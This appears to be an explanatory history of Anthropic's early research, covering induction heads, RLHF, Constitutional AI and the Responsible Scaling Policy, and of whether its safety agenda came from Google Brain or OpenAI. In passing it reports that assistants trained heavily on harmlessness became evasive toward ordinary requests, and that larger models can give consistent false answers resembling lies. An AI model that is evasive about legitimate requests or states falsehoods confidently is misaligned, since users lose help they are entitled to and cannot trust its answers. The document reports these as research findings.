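- **A change of design.** The researchers modified the heads so that each position could also be found by the token before it, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper ones gained it earlier.
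- **Removal.** When the researchers took the induction heads out of small models that had only attention heads, almost all in-context learning disappeared.
- **Less literal copying.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the test on random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier language that should come next.

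"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) gives strong evidence that induction heads produce much of the in-context learning in small models. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two appear at the same point in training, when something else may also have changed. The researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models, which would have taken a lot of compute. They also couldn't fully explain why their measure of in-context learning was nearly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first few tokens.

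Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently found induction heads in two-layer models. They replaced each head's behaviour with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head was removed. For the first-layer head that looks one token back, the idealised version recovered 99%. For the induction head, exact matching recovered about 65%, and allowing for a slightly longer pattern added another 10 points. The simple description of induction heads is therefore largely right but incomplete.

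This research combined two subjects that Anthropic's founders had mostly published on separately at OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that one-layer transformers didn't follow the same scaling law as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues suggested, plausibly, that this is because one layer can't form induction heads. As far as they knew, nobody had previously used the circuits inside a network to explain a sudden change in its training.

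### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022) examines what scaling laws mean for society. A developer can predict quite accurately how far a larger model's loss will fall, but not which new abilities it will have, what people will ask it or how it will answer. The researchers argued that predictable improvement in loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, but that the unpredictability of their abilities and use makes it hard to know the consequences of releasing them.

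Their best-known example was GPT-3's three-digit addition, where accuracy jumped from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that he worried AI systems might change very fast as they approached human ability, and that such jumps were a small, safe version of that problem. He wasn't sure the comparison would hold, but he wanted to study sudden changes before they mattered more.

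Daniela Amodei said in the same interview that models of different sizes have different safety problems. When a small model can't answer a question correctly, its output may be incoherent, while a larger model may produce a consistent false answer that looks like a lie even without any intent to deceive.

In one experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the models weren't built for. Larger models approached the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use. They also became more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants. A developer who looked only at the falling loss wouldn't have known about the ability or the bias.

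The paper's recommendations were about policy. They included giving academic researchers more computing power, improving red teaming and testing new ways for governments to oversee AI.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" drew mostly on OpenAI's work for its scaling laws, its main examples of abilities that appear suddenly, and its general approach. The approach resembles that of "AI and Compute", which Danny Hernandez also worked on. Anthropic contributed the argument that smooth scaling and sudden surprises together create a policy problem.

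### A helpful and harmless assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the full RLHF method to Anthropic's models. As in Anthropic's red-teaming study, contractors chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly left honesty to other methods.

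RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but generally made the two largest better. It also worked on models trained specially for programming, without making their code worse. These results supported the company's view that safety training needn't make a large model less useful.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and models trained heavily on harmlessness became evasive. This was partly because contractors in the hostile conversations picked the worse reply, so the preference model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a good response to a difficult request.

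OpenAI had developed nearly all of the method for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic added an early stage of training on public comparisons, collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and updated its models about once a week with new feedback.

The researchers also kept the penalty for drifting from the original model, the part of RLHF most clearly linked to Google Brain, but they set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. They found that an assistant's reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the original model, so each further gain in reward required a larger change in the model.

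### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced people's judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by a short list of written principles that the researchers called a constitution. The researchers wanted a method that would still work when people could no longer check everything an AI system did, which is close to the problem that Amodei and colleagues had called scalable oversight in 2016.

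The first stage trains the model on its own corrections. It starts with an assistant that people have trained only to be helpful and that often complies with harmful requests. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant may recommend an app.

1. The researchers show the assistant its reply, together with a principle drawn at random from 16, and ask it to explain what is harmful about the reply. It might answer that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal.
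2. They ask it to rewrite the reply to remove the harm. It now advises against breaking in.
3. They repeat this with other principles, then train a language model on the revised replies.

The second stage is a version of RLHF that the researchers called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model from the first stage writes two replies to each harmful request. Another model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better according to a given principle. If it gives 70% probability to the first reply and 30% to the second, those numbers become the training target for a preference model. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on the preference model's scores.

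People still wrote the principles and the example critiques and supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness, but they didn't label which replies were harmful.

In the main result, contractors judged the new assistants about as helpful as ones trained with human labels for harm, and less harmful. The new assistants were also less evasive and usually explained why they wouldn't help. However, the researchers had told the contractors to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones. The people who trained the older assistants hadn't been given that instruction, so part of the difference comes from a change in what the company asked for. With too much training, some assistants became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies.

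The founders describe Constitutional AI as one of the company's first big research ideas. In Anthropic's 2024 video, one of them recalls Kaplan saying, at the start of the company, that they were "just gonna write a constitution for a language model" and that this would change all of the model's behaviour. The idea sounded "incredibly crazy" at the time.

The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the founder who replies is apparently Kaplan. He says he and Dario Amodei had talked about the idea for a while, and the first versions were quite complicated. They gradually simplified it to telling a model what to look for and letting it choose, since AI systems were good at multiple-choice exams. Another founder, probably Amodei, connects this to his "big blob of compute" theory. He thinks that if researchers can give an AI system data and a clear target, they can find a way to make it learn.

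If Kaplan and Amodei had already been discussing the idea for a while when Anthropic began, they may have had some of those conversations at OpenAI. Neither founder gives a date. The simplification Kaplan describes probably happened at Anthropic, which also published the first full description of the method.

Several of the ideas in Constitutional AI had appeared earlier. In 2018, Amodei co-wrote two OpenAI proposals for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, one of which had two systems debate in front of a human judge. In June 2022, OpenAI published research on models that write critiques of summaries to help people find mistakes. That September, DeepMind described Sparrow, an assistant trained to follow written rules, with people judging whether it had broken them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that other research on critiques was very similar to their first stage. Their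 main advance was to replace human labels for harm with a model's judgments based on written principles, and to show that this worked on a large assistant.

### Inherited and new methods

| Paper | Method inherited | Where people built it | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | GPT-3's training recipe, scaling laws and the 2017 preference formula | OpenAI, with DeepMind on the preference formula | The helpful, honest and harmless standard, context distillation and early training on public comparisons |
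| Elhage and colleagues, December 2021 | Reading circuits from a network's weights | OpenAI, building on image research at Google | A way to analyse attention heads, and the discovery of induction heads |
| Ganguli and colleagues, February 2022 | Scaling laws | OpenAI, after earlier work at Baidu | The policy argument about smooth scaling and sudden abilities |
| Olsson and colleagues, March 2022 | The framework for attention heads, and comparing losses at different positions | Anthropic for the framework, OpenAI for the measure | Evidence linking a circuit to a sudden change during training |
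| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | RLHF for language models | OpenAI | Separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with weekly updates |
| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | RLHF, and AI systems that help supervise others | OpenAI, then Anthropic's own RLHF work | Written principles and AI judgments in place of human labels for harm |

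## Whether one safety agenda travelled with the founders

Anthropic's first papers relied mostly on methods from OpenAI, but the founders could have used those methods to carry out an agenda that some of them had already formed at Google Brain.

### The seven items by origin

The table shows where each item in the 2021 announcement first appeared, where the version Anthropic inherited was built, and which founders had worked on it. The last row covers adversarial examples, which Anthropic left off its list.

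| Item | First statement | Working method | Founders involved, and where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Google Brain for the list as a whole, though several of the problems are older | None, since Anthropic took no method from it | Dario Amodei and Olah, Google Brain |
| Human preferences (2017) | Universities, by 2012 | OpenAI, with DeepMind at first | Dario Amodei and Brown, OpenAI |
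| AI and Compute (2018) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Dario Amodei, OpenAI |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI | Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei, OpenAI |
| Circuits (2020) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with tools from Google | Olah, OpenAI |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Google's transformer | Five of the seven, OpenAI |
| Multimodal neurons (2021) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with tools from Google | Olah, OpenAI |
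| *Adversarial examples (not on the list)* | Google Brain for the patch attack | None | Brown, Google Brain |

Leaving out the last row, the count is:

| | First statement | Working method | Founders' own work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Brain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No method to credit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI is ahead in every column. Its lead is smallest for first statements, because university researchers had already learned rewards from preferences and Baidu had already measured scaling laws.

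Google Brain's score depends on how credit is assigned. It falls to zero if each problem in the 2016 paper is credited to whoever described it first. It rises to five if a laboratory gets credit for any research that an item depended on, since both interpretability items used Google's tools, and scaling laws and GPT-3 used the transformer. The penalty in RLHF for language models also came partly from Google Brain, which would raise the score to six. But by that rule, Google Brain would get credit for the agenda of almost any company that trained language models in 2021.

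Dario Amodei or Olah worked on each of the seven items, and both men had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. Crediting items by the researchers' careers therefore assigns all seven to both labs. The career link to Google Brain may be why a Google Brain agenda sounds plausible.

### Two explanations

A coherent safety agenda may have existed at Google Brain by 2016 and moved with the people who wrote it to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. If so, documents from 2016 should contain most of what Anthropic planned in 2021, OpenAI's safety team should have worked on the same agenda from the start, and the people who wrote it should be prominent among Anthropic's founders.

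Alternatively, people may have combined separate lines of research into one agenda, either at OpenAI between about 2018 and 2020 or later at Anthropic. If so, early statements of the agenda should lack at least one major part, and different people should have brought the parts at different times. The founders should also remember combining them at OpenAI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits the joining explanation better. It covers human feedback under scalable oversight, but it mentions interpretability in only one line and doesn't propose building larger models to study them. Still, a paper written to persuade sceptical colleagues may leave out some of what its authors were thinking, so what they said soon afterwards is also relevant evidence.

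### Amodei in 2017 and 2022

Amodei's general approach to safety research hardly changed between 2017 and 2022. In July 2017, Wiblin summarised it as working on practical problems that give feedback now, in ways that researchers can extend as machine learning develops. In March 2022, Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic wanted methods that help with today's problems and also generalise to future ones, or at least teach something about them. He suggested using current models "as a laboratory".

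This continuity is real and goes back to Google Brain, since the 2016 paper also focused on problems that were ready for experiments. But Steinhardt had taken much the same approach in his 2015 essay at Stanford, so it wasn't unique to Google Brain. The approach is also too general to determine what a researcher should work on.

The systems Amodei wanted to study did change. In 2017 he told Wiblin that a very powerful system could go wrong in the same kind of way as a simple agent playing a video game, because either could have the wrong objective. By 2022 he was interested in large models that would respond to anything a person typed, were unpredictable, and held more knowledge than people did in a few narrow areas. His example was cricket, which he knew nothing about. He thought models with some of the worrying properties of future systems had existed for only a couple of years, and might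 not have existed five years earlier.

If Amodei is right, there was nothing suitable to experiment on five years earlier, in 2017, so nobody at Google Brain in 2016 could have planned Anthropic's experiments in any detail.

The best evidence for an early agenda is *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, also from July 2017. Amodei's main example of useful safety research was teaching systems complicated goals, as in the new work on human preferences. He also wanted more research on transparency and on adversarial examples. These three subjects are close to the aims Anthropic announced four years later, which were to build human feedback into AI models and make them more interpretable and reliable.

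So one founder had most of the list in mind by mid-2017. But he had left Google a year earlier, and he named transparency and adversarial examples as areas that needed work, not as things his team was doing.

His list did not include scaling, which came up in the same conversation only as a danger. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, needed little beyond existing methods and a lot of scaling, it would arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research to catch up. By 2022, Amodei described scaling as central both to how AI would progress and to how researchers should approach safety.

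### The safety team at OpenAI

Part of the 2016 agenda moved to OpenAI with Amodei. He told Wiblin that he had been excited about Universe, an OpenAI project that let programs play thousands of browser games by reading the pixels on the screen. He wanted to train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and see how it misbehaved. Such an experiment tests distributional shift, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

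Universe, which Amodei called a little ahead of its time, didn't work well. The many copies of a program that were learning at once could not stay in sync, which caused trouble for the learning algorithms. By July 2017, OpenAI was giving the project less emphasis.

The safety team was then just Amodei and Christiano, at a laboratory that focused on reinforcement learning. The team also did a little work on how AI organisations could cooperate with each other and with policymakers.

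Microsoft's biography of Amodei describes a broader team, whose research included putting people into the training loop, safe exploration and interpretability. Safe exploration comes from the 2016 list. Interpretability was probably added later, around the time Olah arrived in 2018, but the biography is undated, so this is uncertain. Scaling does not appear in the biography.

OpenAI took up several of Google Brain's 2016 problems, but Anthropic kept only some of them. None of the items on Anthropic's 2021 list came from the work on games, distributional shift or safe exploration. Work on human feedback continued, with interpretability and scaling added. This suggests that no single agenda travelled all the way from Google Brain to Anthropic, since the parts that left with Amodei in 2016 should then have been more prominent in 2021.

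The founders say they put the agenda together at OpenAI. In the 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei described Anthropic as a "focused research bet" by a small group with a coherent vision. Her brother said the seven had been making this bet inside OpenAI, and summed it up as "basically scaling plus safety". They came to think the bet needed an organisation that would make all its strategic decisions with it in mind.

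Dario Amodei dated the scaling half more exactly in a 2025 public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise that simple algorithms get better at all kinds of mental tasks with more data and computing power. They measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicted that it would continue for models costing billions.

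The dates of the papers support the founders' account, although founders have an obvious reason to tell a neat story about a successful bet. OpenAI applied human feedback to a language model in 2019 and published its scaling laws in January 2020.

Researchers combined scaling and human feedback at OpenAI, but they applied interpretability to large language models mostly later, at Anthropic. Olah's published circuits research at OpenAI dealt with image models, and he did most of his work on language models at Anthropic.

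The short biography on Amodei's website is weak evidence for the same conclusion. He lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 under his time at OpenAI and calls himself a co-inventor of RLHF, but for Google Brain he gives only his job title, senior research scientist. If he thought he had brought Anthropic's research plan from Google Brain, he might have mentioned it.

### A group of friends

Alternatively, the founders may have liked one another and approached problems in a similar way without bringing any agenda with them.

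Many of the founders had met before any of this research began. In Anthropic's 2024 video, Olah says that he met Dario Amodei and Kaplan on his first visit to the Bay Area, when he was 19 and they were postdoctoral researchers. Kaplan and Amodei had apparently known each other for longer. A founder who had been a professor, and so must be Kaplan, remembers spending time in graduate school with another founder, apparently Amodei, who had a plan called something like "Project Vannevar" for doing science in the public interest. The 2016 paper thanks Kaplan. Clark, then a journalist, wrote a story about it. Four of the seven founders therefore had some connection with that paper, and only two of the four were at Google.

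They also recruited each other:

- Daniela Amodei introduced her brother to Greg Brockman, her former boss at Stripe, when Brockman was starting OpenAI.
- Dario Amodei showed Kaplan results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that they were very general.
- Kaplan thinks he helped to recruit McCandlish.

One founder, probably Brown, wanted to help with AI safety in 2016 but didn't think he was good enough at mathematics. Some of the people he asked told him he would need to be very good at decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. OpenAI told him engineering would help, and he joined. This view of engineering set OpenAI apart from the more theoretical parts of the field, and it had nothing to do with Google.

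In 2022, Dario Amodei described all seven founders as "fairly empirically minded" people who cared about safety and knew one another from OpenAI, Google Brain and physics. He contrasted this empirical outlook with a more philosophical or theoretical one. He took seriously the argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but doubted that talking about it a lot without experiments had much value.

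The wider circle around Open Philanthropy, which Amodei advised, also mattered. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The founders have also stayed close, and under the share structure in Anthropic's 2026 filing, the seven jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

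Unlike a Google Brain agenda, friendship explains why Kaplan and McCandlish, who had never worked at Google, fitted in easily and led the scaling research, and why seven people with different specialities left OpenAI together.

A shared empirical attitude can't explain what the founders chose to work on. Plenty of machine learning researchers are empirically minded, and the attitude is as compatible with adversarial examples, which the founders dropped, as with circuits, which they kept. Olah's interpretability research was a specific programme with its own methods, and he started it at Google and continued it at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so at least that part of the agenda travelled.

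### The authors who did not come

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, two of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Both were at Google Brain when they wrote it, as was Mané, who was not a founder. Two of six is a small share if the agenda moved with its authors, but they were two of the three from Google Brain.

All the founders came directly from OpenAI, so the absence of Steinhardt, who was at Stanford in 2016, and Mané, who was still at Google in late 2017, means little. The absence of Christiano and Schulman is more informative. Both had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and could have gone with him, but neither did, even though Schulman had helped create PPO and Christiano had more to do with RLHF than anyone else.

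Because of their decisions, Anthropic started without the two people outside Google who had contributed most to human feedback, the method it relied on most. Those decisions needn't reflect any disagreement about research. Anthropic got the method from published papers and from colleagues who had used it.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Accounts of the founders' departure from OpenAI mostly describe reasons other than a refusal to support their research. Leaving over such a refusal would suggest that they had an agenda of their own.

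The early accounts of why the founders left OpenAI are mild. OpenAI said in December 2020 that their new project would probably do less product development and more research. Five months later, the Financial Times, as quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, cited two people familiar with the split who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) says Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model.

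By 2025, Amodei was blaming OpenAI's leaders more openly. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had generally accepted the scaling hypothesis but didn't seem to take seriously the implication that people had to build the technology in the right way. He declined to go into detail.

The detail came out in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Tech Brew, the investigation drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei made at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine also used memos by Ilya Sutskever and described the material as an accumulation of alleged deceptions.

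Much of Amodei's side of the story concerns the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which said OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI and help it instead. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the magazine's account of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

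When Amodei confronted Altman, Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." According to the same notes, some months after the confrontation Altman accused Amodei and his sister of plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and was on OpenAI's board, objected to the new for-profit structure because he thought it seriously undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but OpenAI's minutes record an abstention. He is now Amodei's brother-in-law, so the group of friends overlapped with the critics of OpenAI's structure.

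Amodei's notes are valuable because he wrote them at the time, but he was on one side of the argument. Nolan's sources, several former employees, agree with him in part. They say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some add that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a role.

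Court testimony adds a little support to the view that the dispute was about leadership. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI after the board fired Altman in 2023, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of the combined company. Sutskever was describing another company's reaction, so his testimony is weaker evidence than a document from Anthropic. But people who had left OpenAI over incompatible research plans would have had less reason to be excited about a merger.

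The founders wanted to change who made the decisions. None of these accounts mentions a research method that OpenAI refused to use, and the founders had been doing interpretability, human feedback and scaling research there with a great deal of the company's computing power.

### A company or a nonprofit

The founders didn't all agree on what kind of organisation to start. In Anthropic's video, one of them says he went to OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety. He was reluctant to leave, partly because he didn't know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world. After they left, he argued "for a long time" that they should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research.

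The transcript doesn't name him. He says he trusted Dario and Daniela on the decision, so he is neither of them, but the evidence doesn't show which of the other five he is.

He objected to the scaling half of the bet. A nonprofit that did only safety research would have struggled to pay for the largest models, and another founder says in the same video that AI eventually "required a lot of capital". So at least one founder accepted the plan to build such models as a concession to practical limits. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the founders had shared a complete agenda since Google Brain.

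### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of its best-known ideas about safety, commits the company to stricter safety and security measures as its models become more capable. It wasn't part of the founding agenda. In the 2024 video, a founder, apparently Dario Amodei, says he and Christiano first discussed it in late 2022, almost two years after the company began.

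They first considered capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that somebody would later lift seemed strange, so they replaced it with a series of thresholds. At each one, the developer would test what the model could do and add protections to match. They also thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's policy, so Christiano designed it independently. Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

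Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the levels are modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at level two, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies, but he said they were approaching level three. A model reaches level three if, for example, it could guide an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that would otherwise require something like a doctorate in virology.

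*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined accidents without regard to how powerful a system was, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy makes power the main question. That change makes sense for people who had spent the intervening years watching new abilities appear as models grew.

The policy also shows that the friendships still had influence after the founding. Christiano had never worked at Anthropic, but he and Amodei had stayed connected after they stopped working together at OpenAI.

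Anthropic set out its research philosophy at length in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. This was more than two years after the founding, so the paper is better evidence of what the agenda had become than of where it started. It defends the empirical approach that Amodei had described in 2017 and 2022, and argues that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. It names six research directions, starting with interpretability. Only one of the five problems on the 2016 list, scalable oversight, is among them.
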